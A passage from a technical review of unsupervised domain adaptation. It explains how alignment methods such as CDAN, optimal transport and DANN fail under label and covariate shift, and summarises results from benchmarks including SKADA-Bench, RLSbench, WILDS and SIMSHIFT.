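Several methods try to stop alignment from matching one class to another. Conditional domain-adversarial networks (CDAN), the method that Ito and colleagues use, give the domain classifier the features multiplied by the predicted probability of each class. With 10 classes and 100 features, the classifier receives 1,000 numbers, a block of 100 for each class. If the network is confident that an image shows a 7, only the block for 7 is far from zero, so the domain classifier mostly compares predicted 7s with predicted 7s.

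CDAN uses predictions in place of the missing target labels, which limits what it can guarantee. The predicted class is a function of z, so if z has the same distribution in both domains, the combination of z and the predicted class does too, and the conditional domain classifier has no difference left to detect. The alignment that reverses the labels in the interval example is therefore perfect for CDAN too. CDAN may help training reach a better alignment, but it does not rule out the bad ones. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* that the Jensen-Shannon limit under prior shift also applies to CDAN.

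Optimal transport has a similar weakness, as *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) points out. The optimal plan may send a positive and a negative source example to the same target point, after which no classifier can separate them. Courty and colleagues add a penalty for target points that receive mass from more than one source class. This is the version that made no errors on the crescents at 30 degrees. It needs the class proportions to be the same in both domains, because otherwise some target points must receive mass from the wrong class. However, Courty and colleagues report that small differences do little harm.

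### Generalized label shift

Tachet des Combes and colleagues address changing class proportions directly. A representation satisfies what they call generalized label shift if

p_s(z|y) = p_t(z|y) for every class y.

This is the definition of prior shift with z in place of x. Dogs may look different in photographs and drawings, as long as some representation removes the difference. The condition implies that

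p_t(z) = Σ_y w(y) p_s(z,y), with w(y) = p_t(y)/p_s(y),

so the learner should align the target with a reweighted source. If the share of ill patients rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the weights are 1.8 for ill patients and 0.2 for healthy ones. The reweighted source then also has 90 per cent ill patients, and the minimum combined error of 0.4 no longer applies. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that under generalized label shift, R_s + R_t is at most twice the source error rate of the worst-classified class.

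Tachet des Combes and colleagues find the weights with the confusion-matrix equations from the section on reweighting, and allow no negative weights. They start every weight at 1 and update the weights after each pass through the data, averaging the old and new values. The procedure is circular because the source errors and target predictions come from the network being trained. Suppose the network has no source error and has already aligned the target perfectly with the unweighted source. It then labels half of the target patients as ill, the equations give weights of 1, and the target error stays at 40 per cent or more. The researchers prove more generally that, with no source error and perfect alignment, the estimated weights equal whatever weights the alignment used, whether or not those are the true ones. The weights therefore have to get close to their true values before the alignment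 is complete. In an experiment on digit images, the weights moved steadily towards the true values without quite reaching them.

*Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) instead treats the target as a mixture, estimates each component's share, and uses optimal transport to match components to source classes. In the second laboratory, where 10 per cent of patients cluster at a reading of 5 and 90 per cent at 7, this would give the right prevalence, provided that the lower cluster again contains the healthy patients.

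Correct weights do not guarantee correct alignment. In the interval example the class proportions are equal, so the true weights are 1, and the alignment that reverses the labels still matches the reweighted source perfectly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues exclude such cases by also requiring that each class has its own region of the representation and that this region is the same in both domains. The learner cannot check whether the regions are the same without target labels.

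### Relaxed alignment

Wu and colleagues avoid estimating class proportions by asking for less. Exact alignment requires p_t(z)/p_s(z) = 1 everywhere. They require only that

p_t(z)/p_s(z) ≤ 1 + β,

so that target examples lie where there are enough source examples, while some source examples may have no target counterparts. If ill patients go from 50 to 90 per cent, the ratio has to reach 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a perfect classifier to be possible, so β must be at least 0.8.

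One way to train with this condition is to rank the source examples in each batch by their resemblance to the target, as estimated by the domain classifier, and align the target only with the top 1/(1 + β) of them. With β = 0.8, this is 56 per cent of the source. Ideally, this group contains all the ill patients and a ninth of the healthy ones, so that 90 per cent of it is ill. In the simulation where DANN had 59.1 per cent accuracy, all five versions of relaxed alignment reached at least 99.5 per cent with β = 4. With β = 0.5, which is below the required value, three of the five averaged less than 80 per cent.

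A larger β makes the guarantee weaker, because the target may concentrate on the kinds of examples that the classifier gets wrong. The bound of Wu and colleagues is

R_t ≤ (1 + β) R_s + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃.

Here δ₁ is the share of the target that the source does not cover well enough in the representation, and δ₂ is the share of the source outside two cleanly separated classes. The learner can estimate both. δ₃ depends on the raw inputs and the target labels. It is small if chains of similar inputs with the same label connect almost all target examples to the source.

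In their example, the source has small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target has medium-sized and large ones. The source contains no large dogs, but a series of gradually smaller dogs connects a large dog to the medium-sized ones. If the representation changes smoothly with the input and leaves a gap between the two classes, it cannot map the large dogs to the cat side without splitting this series. This provides a guarantee for inputs outside the source's support, which reweighting cannot provide. The guarantee does not cover the interval example, where nothing connects the inputs between 1 and 2 to those between −1 and 0.

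## Simulations in which the kind of shift is known

With real data, nobody can be sure which kind of shift has occurred, so when a method fails, it is hard to tell whether the method is poor or was correcting for the wrong shift. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the shift. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 "shallow" adaptation methods, which work on fixed features, on four artificial shifts and eight real data sets. It also includes a smaller comparison of deep networks, which learn their own features.

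### Four artificial shifts

Each artificial problem has two input features and two classes. For three of the shifts the source is the same: one class fills a large oval, and the other forms four small clusters along one side of it. Gnassounou, Flamary and colleagues, in *Source code for skada.datasets._samples_generator*, create the targets as follows by default:

- Under covariate shift, most target points come from a small area at the edge of the oval. The chance of selecting a point depends only on its position.
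- Under prior shift, which Lalou and colleagues call target shift, the class in the oval grows from 50 to 90 per cent of the data.
- Under conditional shift, the program multiplies both features by 0.7 and adds 1.
- Subspace shift has a different source, and the program reverses the sign of both features. The sum of the features is close to 0 for one class and close to 2 or −2 for the other, in both domains. The difference between the features also separates the classes, but there the classes trade places.

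Lalou and colleagues adjusted the noise to make the problems harder, so calculations from the default settings are only approximate.

Most adaptation methods have settings that the user must choose, such as the strength of a penalty, and without target labels the user cannot choose them by target accuracy. Lalou and colleagues therefore used nested cross-validation. They set aside 20 per cent of each domain for testing and split the rest into training and validation parts. They compared settings on the validation parts using a score that needs no target labels, then retrained each method with the best-scoring settings and measured its accuracy on the target test data. They repeated this procedure for five random splits.

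Lalou and colleagues chose among several such scores, using for each method the one that led to the highest average target accuracy on the real data sets. A user without target labels could not make that choice, so the real-data results are probably somewhat optimistic.

The table gives target accuracy in per cent. All methods used a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries.

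| | Covariate shift | Prior shift | Conditional shift | Subspace shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 88 | 85 | 66 | 19 |
| Model trained on target labels | 92 | 93 | 82 | 98 |
| Reweighting by input (kernel mean matching) | 89 | 85 | 64 | 16 |
| Reweighting by class | 88 | 86 | 64 | 20 |
| Correlation alignment (CORAL) | 74 | 70 | 76 | 18 |
| Exact optimal transport | 72 | 57 | 82 | 2 |
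| Entropic optimal transport | 71 | 60 | 82 | 12 |

Entropic optimal transport is a variant that spreads each source point's mass over more target points.

Lalou and colleagues conclude that methods tend to do well on the shift they were designed for. The table clearly supports this only for alignment under conditional shift, where both versions of optimal transport do as well as a model trained on target labels. The theory predicts this success, because multiplying by 0.7 and adding 1 neither rotates nor reflects the data, and the class proportions stay the same, so optimal transport can find the mapping and undo it. Even a model trained on target labels reaches only 82 per cent, probably because the program adds the noise after shrinking the data, so the classes move closer together but the noise stays the same size.

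Under prior shift, the same methods do much worse than no adaptation. The class proportions change exactly as in the simulation by Wu and colleagues, so a perfectly aligned model with no source error can have a target accuracy of at most 60 per cent. The five methods in the benchmark that match individual points by optimal transport had accuracies between 57 and 60 per cent. CORAL lost less accuracy, as did linear optimal transport (73 per cent), which moves and stretches the whole source at once. Both match only averages or correlations, so they align the domains less completely and the 60 per cent limit constrains them less.

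Elsemüller and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, found a similar contrast for neural networks that learn from simulated data to estimate a scientific model's parameters. Alignment helped when real data contained noise that the simulation lacked, but it could fail when the simulation assumed the wrong distribution of parameters. This second mismatch is the counterpart of prior shift because the parameters are what the network predicts.

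Alignment also does harm under covariate shift, even though the source data are enough to label every target input. The target occupies a small part of the source's region. To make the domains match, an alignment method has to map the whole source into that part, including points from the far side of the oval and from distant clusters, whose labels may not fit there. The class proportions also differ between the domains. With the default settings, the class in the small clusters falls from half of the data to about a third, which would limit the accuracy of a perfectly aligned model with no source error to about 83 per cent, and the actual results are lower than that.

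Alignment fails under subspace shift for a different reason. Reversing all signs leaves the correlations between features unchanged, so CORAL has almost nothing to correct and performs like the source-only model. Exact optimal transport does worse, with 98 per cent of its labels wrong. It minimises the average squared distance moved, which, judging by the cluster centres, is 2.5 when each class moves onto the other and 5 when each moves onto its own. It therefore swaps the labels, as in the interval example of Zhao and colleagues.

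Subspace shift is also a conditional shift, because the members of each class look different in the target. Exact optimal transport therefore scored 82 per cent under one conditional shift and 2 per cent under another. The result depended on whether the optimal mapping was the correct one, so knowing the kind of shift was not enough to predict it.

### Why reweighting gained so little

Reweighting is the textbook correction for covariate shift, yet it raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. The reason is that the support vector machine had already learned most of the boundary from the source. Lalou and colleagues repeated the simulation with logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary, and with XGBoost, a very flexible method that combines many decision trees. The accuracies under covariate shift were:

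| Classifier | Source-only | Trained on target labels | Reweighted, normal distributions | Reweighted, kernel densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 91% | 89% | 88% |
| Support vector machine | 88% | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| XGBoost | 89% | 89% | 87% | 88% |

One of the two reweighting methods in the table estimates the input densities by fitting a normal distribution to each domain, and the other does so by smoothing the observed points.

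The boundary between the oval and the clusters is curved, so a straight line fitted to the whole source can only approximate it. Within the small target area, a straight line works well. Reweighting makes logistic regression focus on the part of the boundary in that area, which closes most of its gap of 11 percentage points, while XGBoost has no gap to begin with. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, saw a similar effect without any adaptation. When they trained one logistic regression model on labels generated by another, shifting the inputs had only a minor effect on the error.

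Even with logistic regression, results depended on the reweighting method. Kernel mean matching reached 84 per cent, and three other methods stayed within about one point of the baseline. The method that trains a classifier to tell the domains apart fell to 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. Its weights may have concentrated on a few source examples, a known risk when the classifier is very confident. Only three of the seven methods clearly outperformed the source-only model, although Lalou and colleagues state that reweighting significantly outperforms it when the classifier is linear.

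### Choosing settings without target labels

Lalou and colleagues also chose the settings using target labels, to see how much accuracy the methods lose without them. With these settings, the accuracy of reweighting by class under prior shift rose from 86 to 93 per cent, as good as training on the target. Transfer subspace learning looks for a projection that separates the classes and makes the domains look alike. Its accuracy under subspace shift rose from 20 to 86 per cent. Both methods could correct the shift they were designed for, but not with the settings chosen using label-free scores.

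Better settings also removed most of the harm from optimal transport under covariate shift. The entropic version rose from 71 to 89 per cent, only one point above the source-only model. But under prior shift, exact optimal transport improved only from 57 to 63 per cent, and the entropic version from 60 to 61. This fits the theory, since the limit under prior shift applies to any close alignment, whatever the settings.

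The scores themselves varied greatly in quality. Across methods and data sets, Lalou and colleagues compared each score with the accuracy on target test data:

- Circular validation had a correlation of 0.71. It adapts a model to the target, uses it to label the target inputs, then adapts back to the source with those labels and checks how many of the original source labels it recovers.
- Importance weighting had a correlation of 0.56. It calculates accuracy on source examples, reweighted to resemble the target.
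- MixVal had a correlation of 0.34. It blends pairs of target inputs and checks whether the predictions for the blends are consistent with those for the originals.
- The other three scores had correlations of at most 0.06. One of them measures how undecided the model is about target inputs, which cannot reveal a model that is confident and wrong.

Even with the two best scores, a value close to 1 could mean a target accuracy anywhere between 50 and 100 per cent. No score can avoid this problem completely. For example, if a method swaps two classes when adapting to the target and swaps them again when adapting back to the source, circular validation gives it a perfect score.

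Relying on these scores lowered accuracy by up to 10 per cent for some of the more adjustable methods, including kernel mean matching and entropic optimal transport. In *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods*, Salvador and colleagues (2023) found that methods for targets with only some of the source's classes lost up to 30 percentage points. Many published results avoid the problem in unrealistic ways. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) criticises researchers for tuning methods on target test labels, which made progress look greater than it was. Lalou and colleagues found that the original papers on several of their 20 methods described no procedure for choosing settings.

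### The same methods on real data

Because the simulations change one thing at a time, they can show what a particular shift does to a method, but not how common each kind of shift is. Each simulation covers only one of the many possible shifts of its kind. The benchmark's real data sets contain 51 pairs of source and target with unknown shifts. Lalou and colleagues used pretrained networks to convert images and text into features, except for the digits, where they used the pixels. The table shows average target accuracy in per cent.

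| Data set | What differs between domains | Source-only | Trained on target labels | Kernel mean matching | Linear optimal transport | Entropic optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 | Camera or image source | 65 | 89 | 64 | 66 | 64 |
| Office-Home | Style of image | 56 | 80 | 54 | 57 | 58 |
| Handwritten digits | Collection | 54 | 96 | 52 | 64 | 60 |
| Newsgroup posts | Topics | 59 | 100 | 70 | 82 | 83 |
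| Amazon reviews | Type of product | 70 | 73 | 57 | 70 | 62 |
| Mushrooms | Shape of stalk | 72 | 100 | 74 | 76 | 75 |
| Phishing websites | Availability of an IP address | 91 | 97 | 91 | 91 | 86 |
| Brain signals | Recording session | 55 | 64 | 52 | 61 | 54 |

Linear optimal transport had the best average rank of the 20 methods, followed by CORAL. Averaged over the eight data sets, accuracy was 65 per cent for the source-only model, 71 per cent for linear optimal transport and 87 per cent for a model trained on target labels. Linear optimal transport therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the other two models, and half of its total gain came from the newsgroup posts.

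Lalou and colleagues recommend simple linear methods as a safe default when the kind of shift is unknown. Linear optimal transport never fell below the source-only model on the real data sets, but in the simulations it lost 15 percentage points under covariate shift and 12 under prior shift. This may be because few of the real data sets have such a concentrated covariate shift or such a large change in class proportions. The advice may therefore be unsafe for a clinic during an outbreak, when the share of ill patients has changed a lot.

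On the Amazon reviews, entropic optimal transport lost 8 points on average, though it gained 24 on the newsgroup posts. Lalou and colleagues attribute the losses on the reviews to prior shift. There was also little to gain there, because in nine of the twelve pairs a model trained on target labels was at most 3 percentage points better than the source-only model.

Most reweighting methods stayed close to the source-only model. Lalou and colleagues suspect that source and target often have different supports, especially in the image data. Tuning then tends to select nearly equal weights, which amounts to no adaptation. They describe reweighting as fairly robust to negative transfer, but kernel mean matching lost 13 points on the Amazon reviews. The method that fits a normal distribution to each domain did even worse. It was among the best under the simulated covariate shift, which had two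 features, but its accuracy on the digits, which had 50, was 11 per cent, about the same as guessing. It may have put almost all the weight on a few examples, which happens more easily with many features.

### Deep networks

Lalou and colleagues also tested seven deep methods on the three image data sets and the brain signals. For the digits, the choice of features mattered more than adaptation. A source-only network that learned its own features had an accuracy of 85 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the best shallow method. Adaptation raised the network's accuracy to as much as 93 per cent.

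The best deep method overall, minimum class confusion, penalises a network for confusing classes on target inputs and does not explicitly align the domains. It raised accuracy from 77 to 83 per cent on Office31 and from 58 to 66 per cent on Office-Home. DeepJDOT, which aligns features by optimal transport, reached 82 and 62 per cent. Networks trained on target labels reached 96 and 83 per cent, so most of the gap remained. These results are less certain than those for shallow methods because they come from a single split of the data.

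Lalou and colleagues attribute the success on images to deep networks' ability to separate what a picture shows from its style. If only the style has changed, a network can keep the content and discard the rest, as subspace methods assume. Deep networks had no such advantage on the brain signals. Each session has only 288 recordings per person, and a network trained on target labels reached 56 per cent accuracy, barely better than the source-only network's 54 per cent. None of the seven methods improved on the source-only network there, and domain-adversarial training reduced its accuracy to 41 per cent. Linear optimal transport reached 61 per cent, using features that researchers had designed for such signals.

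## Benchmark experiments on real data

In real target data, p(x|y) usually changes in ways nobody has measured. Researchers can still control part of the shift, for example by resampling the target to change its class proportions by a known amount.

### Digits

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues used images of digits to test their limit on alignment under prior shift. They trained DANN on pairs from three collections: MNIST and USPS (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). They converted every image to 16 by 16 grey pixels so the same small network could process them all. In the four pairs they plotted, target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving.

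Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to prior shift. The digits occur in different proportions in the three collections, so very close alignment forces errors. The experiment fits this explanation but does not rule out others, because the digits also look different across the collections. If DANN had matched some of the 3s in one collection to 8s in another, target accuracy could have declined even with equal proportions. Further experiments with artificially unbalanced data and larger networks showed the same pattern, which makes the explanation more plausible.

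### Class proportions that change by a known amount

In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) varied class proportions on a much larger scale. They formed 56 source-target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, pairing, for example, photographs with sketches, or satellite images from different years. They kept the existing differences in appearance and resampled the target to change its class proportions, a combination they call relaxed label shift. Their real-world example is the COVID-19 epidemic, in which the share of positive patients changed at the same time as the treatments, the ages of the infected and the virus itself.

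They drew the new proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions:

p_t(y) ~ Dirichlet(α · p₀(y)),

where p₀(y) are the target's original proportions. The draws average out to p₀, and α determines how far a single draw tends to stray from it. With two equally common classes, the chance that one class makes up more than 90 per cent of the target is about 0.2 per cent for α = 10 and 62 per cent for α = 0.5. Garg and colleagues used four values of α as well as the original proportions, with two random seeds each, which gives 560 pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models with 13 methods.

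When class proportions changed little or not at all, the methods often improved on the source-only model. At α = 0.5, all of them except Noisy Student did worse than it. Noisy Student fully trains a model on the source, uses it to label the target inputs, and then trains a new model on those labels as well.

Prior shift harms alignment and self-training methods for different reasons. Alignment methods are limited by the minimum combined error. Self-training methods learn from pseudo-labels, the model's own predictions for target inputs, which lean towards the source's class proportions. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how errors then accumulate as the model trains on its own incorrect pseudo-labels.

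Adaptive batch normalisation has a similar weakness. Many image networks rescale their internal features using averages and variances from the source data, and adaptive batch normalisation recomputes them on the target data. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, give an example with one feature, which is centred at −2 for one class and at 2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A model with its boundary at 0 misclassifies 2.3 per cent of cases, whatever the class proportions. If the class centred at −2 grows from half to seven eighths of the target data, the feature's overall average falls from 0 to −1.5. The method shifts that average back to 0, which moves the centre of the larger class to −0.5, much closer to the boundary, and the error rises to 27 per cent.

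### Two corrections

Garg and colleagues combined two existing corrections that work with almost any adaptation method:

1. Before each pass through the data, the model predicts labels for the target inputs, and the learner samples equally from every predicted class. It also samples equally from every source class, so that the method adapts between two roughly balanced samples.
2. After training, the learner estimates the target's class proportions with a method for prior shift, multiplies the predicted probabilities by them, and rescales.

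The first correction depends on how accurate the model's predictions are. Suppose 90 per cent of target patients are ill and the model classifies 80 per cent of each class correctly. Sampling equally from the predicted classes then reduces the share of ill patients only to 83 per cent. If the model classifies 95 per cent of each class correctly, the share falls to 66 per cent. The second correction is not guaranteed to work in this setting, because the estimators assume that p(x|y) stays the same.

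Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. They helped more than importance-weighted DANN, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues designed for this kind of mixed shift. Importance-weighted DANN improved on ordinary DANN but was often less accurate than the source-only model when the shift was severe.

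The best method depended on the kind of data. For images, the best overall was FixMatch with both corrections. FixMatch predicts a label from a slightly altered image and trains the network to give the same label to a heavily altered version. For tables, the best was the class-conditional version of DANN, also with both corrections. For text, the best was the source-only model with its output probabilities corrected, so adapting the network itself didn't improve the results further.

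Sun and colleagues correct the pseudo-labels during training instead, but more cautiously. If M is the ratio of a class's target share to its source share, they multiply its predicted probability by

1 / (1.5 + exp(−√M)).

If the share of ill patients rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the method favours "ill" over "healthy" by a factor of 1.2, whereas the full correction for prior shift would use a factor of 9. It therefore changes only predictions that were nearly tied, which limits the damage if the estimated proportions are wrong. Sun and colleagues report more accurate pseudo-labels on every task they took from two image benchmarks, Office-Home and DomainNet.

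### The shifts separately and together

In most of these datasets, nobody knows exactly how the appearance of each class changes. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) studies the same combination in an artificial problem where both changes are known. A network estimates the energy of an air shower, the cascade of particles that a cosmic ray sets off in the atmosphere, from the signals at nine detectors. Kharuk could create conditional shifts by changing the shape of the recorded pulses and the rate at which the signal weakens with distance, and a prior shift by changing the distribution of energies.

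The table shows the distance between the estimated and true distributions of energy in the target. About 0.003 is the lowest achievable value.

| What changes | Source-only | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse shape | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Weakening with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Distribution of energies | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Weakening with distance and distribution of energies | 0.143 | 0.14 |

DANN removed almost all of the error caused by each conditional shift. Under prior shift alone, the source-only model was as good as possible, and DANN made it slightly worse. The harm was small at moderate settings because target events looked like source events of the same energy, so the source labels also constrained the target predictions. When the events' appearance also changed, the network could distort its target predictions without increasing its source error. DANN then exaggerated the energy differences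 between events, whereas the source-only model had understated them.

Kharuk's remedy reweights the simulated events during alignment so that the predicted energies have the same distribution in both domains. Ordinary DANN performed better when the two energy distributions were already close, but the reweighted version limited the error when they were not.

The experiment also casts doubt on the usual explanation that alignment works by making the domains harder to tell apart. In the test with a changed weakening rate, Kharuk trained a new classifier to tell source from target using the network's features. It was right 83 per cent of the time before adaptation and 94 per cent afterwards. DANN had greatly improved the predictions while making the domains easier to tell apart, so better accuracy from an alignment method does not prove that the method aligned the domains. The network had learned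 to take the weakening rate into account when estimating energy, so its features had to contain that rate, which differs between the domains.

### Failures with unchanged classes and labels

Alignment can also fail when class proportions and labelling stay the same. Burns and Steinhardt tested adaptive batch normalisation on altered versions of CIFAR-10, ImageNet (a large photograph collection) and the smaller TinyImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

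| Target images | Source-only | Adaptive batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and similar corruptions | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet with the same kinds of corruption | 38.1 | 46.9 |
| ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10 with black borders | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| TinyImageNet with black borders | 22.6 | 11.8 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | 94.8 | 92.8 |

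The method can exactly undo a shift that turns each feature value v into av + b, if a and b are the same for every image and position. Blur and noise are similar because they affect whole images in roughly the same way. Theory also predicts that alignment will work in this case, where one dataset is a distorted copy of the other.

A black border breaks the assumption because it changes the edges of an image but not the centre. The network averages each feature over the whole image, so the border changes the average, and the correction then rescales the centre too. In a simple example with two positions, Burns and Steinhardt show that blanking out the uninformative position can move a whole class onto the decision boundary, so the model misclassifies half of that class.

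Burns and Steinhardt describe this failure as possible even under covariate shift, which is true only in the loose sense of the term, because the training images have no black borders. The drop in accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images is a better example of covariate shift. The model was trained on randomly cropped and padded images and tested on uncropped ones. Since some training images were cropped only slightly or not at all, the source covered the target well, and the source-only model needed no correction. Adaptation nevertheless lowered accuracy by 2 points. When they recomputed the averages from target images cropped in the same random way, accuracy returned to 94.8 per cent.

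Two years later, Garg and colleagues found that adding their two corrections often made adaptive batch normalisation one of the best methods for images under extreme changes in class proportions.

### Shifts from practice

Many adaptation benchmarks use photographs as one domain and drawings or computer-generated images as the other. WILDS instead collects shifts that occur when people use models in practice, such as a change to new hospitals or wildlife cameras. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight WILDS datasets and tested whether existing methods could use them.

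The table shows results for the six datasets on which both CORAL and DANN were tested. SwAV learns features from the unlabelled images before the network is trained on any labels. Higher numbers are better, but the measures differ between rows.

| Task | Source-only | CORAL | DANN | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use in satellite images, later years | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
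| Animal species, new cameras | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Activity of molecules, new structures | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 27.5 | – |
| Star ratings of reviews, new reviewers | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | – | – |

CORAL and DANN did not beat the source-only model on any of the six datasets, although some of the differences are within random variation. Only Noisy Student and SwAV clearly improved on it, and only on the first two datasets. No method clearly improved on it for the remaining two datasets, which involve detecting wheat heads and toxic comments.

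Sagawa and colleagues checked their implementations on the shift from photographs to sketches in DomainNet, where every method except CORAL beat the source-only model. Good results on the popular benchmarks therefore did not carry over to these practical shifts. FixMatch did very well on the sketches but reached only 71.0 per cent on the tumours, 11 points below the source-only model. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that this is because FixMatch updates its pseudo-labels continually from the start of training, whereas Noisy Student generates them only after its first model is fully trained. FixMatch later did well in the image experiments of Garg and colleagues, but that result is an average over many datasets, most of them everyday photographs or drawings.

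On the tumour images, knowledge about the shift helped more than alignment did. Hospitals stain tissue differently, which changes its colour. Randomly altering the training images, including their colours, raised the source-only model's accuracy from 70.8 to 82.0 per cent without any target data. This works because the researchers know that changing the colour does not change the diagnosis. They had no comparable alterations for molecules or text.

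For two of the image tasks, Sagawa and colleagues also had labels for the extra images. Training on these labels raised the score from 34.8 to 58.7 for land use and from 32.2 to 44.0 for animals. Much better models were possible, but the methods could not produce them from the inputs alone. The animal experiment is not strictly unsupervised domain adaptation, because the unlabelled images did not come from the target cameras.

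WILDS cannot show which kind of shift caused the failures. New cameras differ in lighting, background and the frequency of each species, so p(x|y) and p(y) change together.

### Engineering simulations

In some problems, the rule connecting inputs to outputs is certain to be the same in source and target. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025, tests the adaptation of neural surrogates, which are networks that quickly approximate slow physical simulations. The inputs describe a design, such as the thickness of a metal sheet, and the output is the simulated result, such as the stress at each point. The same simulator produces the source and target outputs, so each input has one correct output. But source and target cover separate ranges of the most important input, so the source has no examples in the target's range.

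Setinek and colleagues tested four alignment methods on four tasks in 1,508 training runs. The table shows the best adapted model for each task, with the error before and after adaptation. The last column gives the error in a quantity that engineers use, such as the stress along a line through the sheet.

| Task | Target error | Source error | Error in the engineering quantity (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
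| Hot rolling of metal | 0.261 → 0.199 | 0.024 → 0.020 | 0.117 → 0.101 |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.072 → 0.055 | 0.067 → 0.053 | 0.032 → 0.132 |
| Electric motor | 0.057 → 0.043 | 0.059 → 0.044 | 0.044 → 0.040 |
| Heat sink | 0.490 → 0.365 | 0.428 → 0.315 | 0.023 → 0.030 |

Average target error fell by about a quarter in every task. However, source error fell by a similar proportion in three of the four tasks. Much of the gain may therefore come from a general improvement in training rather than from correcting the shift, since the alignment penalty also acts as regularisation. In sheet metal forming, the average error fell, but the error in the stress that engineers care about quadrupled.

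Setinek and colleagues chose the combinations in the table by their target error, so a user without target labels should expect somewhat worse results. Two of their methods for choosing settings rely on importance weighting, which has no sound basis here because the source and target ranges do not overlap.

### Large pretrained models

Sagawa and colleagues suggested in 2021 that training on very large and varied datasets might help where adaptation had failed. *PAS* (2026) reports that in 2022 experiments, the best pretrained image networks, without any target data, outperformed the best adaptation methods of the time. With a modern pretrained network, older adaptation methods did better than newer ones, but none was consistently best, and negative transfer still occurred.

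Experiments often retrain the pretrained network during adaptation, which makes it hard to tell what the adaptation itself contributed. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) therefore keeps the network fixed when transferring sentiment classifiers between types of text. With small networks, DANN and MMD performed worse when combined with a contrastive loss, which pulls similar examples together.

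The largest recent gains with pretrained models seem to come from correcting class proportions. *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision–Language Models* (2026) adapts CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, to four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and unusually difficult photographs. All settings came from ordinary ImageNet, so the method used no target labels. Average accuracy rose from 59.5 to 79.5 per cent when only a few of the possible classes occurred in the target, but by only 0.7 points when all of them did, although the images differed from ordinary photographs in the same ways. The method apparently gains most by working out which classes are present, an extreme case of correcting for prior shift.

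### Unknown shifts and target labels

A difference in appearance between two domains is not enough to identify the kind of shift. Jiao and colleagues make this point about Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources that they use to test a method for covariate shift. On other real datasets, they create an artificial covariate shift by choosing examples according to their inputs alone.

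Holding one factor fixed in natural data is difficult. *Ego4OOD* (2026), a video benchmark for models that receive no target data in training, limits concept shift by using clearly defined categories. But the videos come from different places, and reserving one place for testing also changes the class proportions.

Medical data often mix shifts in this way. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) tested ten adaptation methods in eleven scenarios with brain scans, chest X-rays and images of the retina. In one scenario, 23 per cent of the source X-rays and 73 per cent of the target X-rays show pneumonia, and the target patients are children. A poor result there could come from the changed proportions, differences in the patients' anatomy or how each collection defines pneumonia. The retina images are a rare exception because two types of scanner recorded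 the same patients, so the diagnoses and class proportions are identical and only the appearance of the images differs. The best of the adapted models beat the source-only model in both directions between these scanners, as it did in the other nine scenarios, but Xiong and colleagues used target labels to pick it.

Adaptation can look much better than it is when researchers use target labels to choose the adapted model but not the source-only model. For one pair of brain-scan collections, the best adapted model had an accuracy of 93.2 per cent and the best source-only model 88.2 per cent, both chosen with target labels. When the researchers instead chose both models with the most successful of 13 label-free scores, the accuracies were 85.7 and 80.9 per cent. Adaptation gained about 5 points either way, but comparing the adapted model chosen with target labels to the source-only model chosen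 without them would suggest a gain of 12 points. Even the 93.2 per cent may partly reflect luck, because it is the best result from more than 1,000 candidates on test sets of about 80 people.

The other benchmarks differ in how they handle this problem. Garg and colleagues used accuracy on held-out source data to decide when to stop training. Using target labels for that decision made a difference of about 2 points on image data and 8 on tabular data. Sagawa and colleagues tuned their methods on labelled data from further domains, such as another hospital. This keeps the target labels hidden but requires labelled data that many users lack. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026, *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*) chose the model that agreed best with the combined predictions of many candidates, which reduced the loss caused by missing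 target labels from 9.3 to 6.4 points.

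## Measurements of which shifts occur in real data

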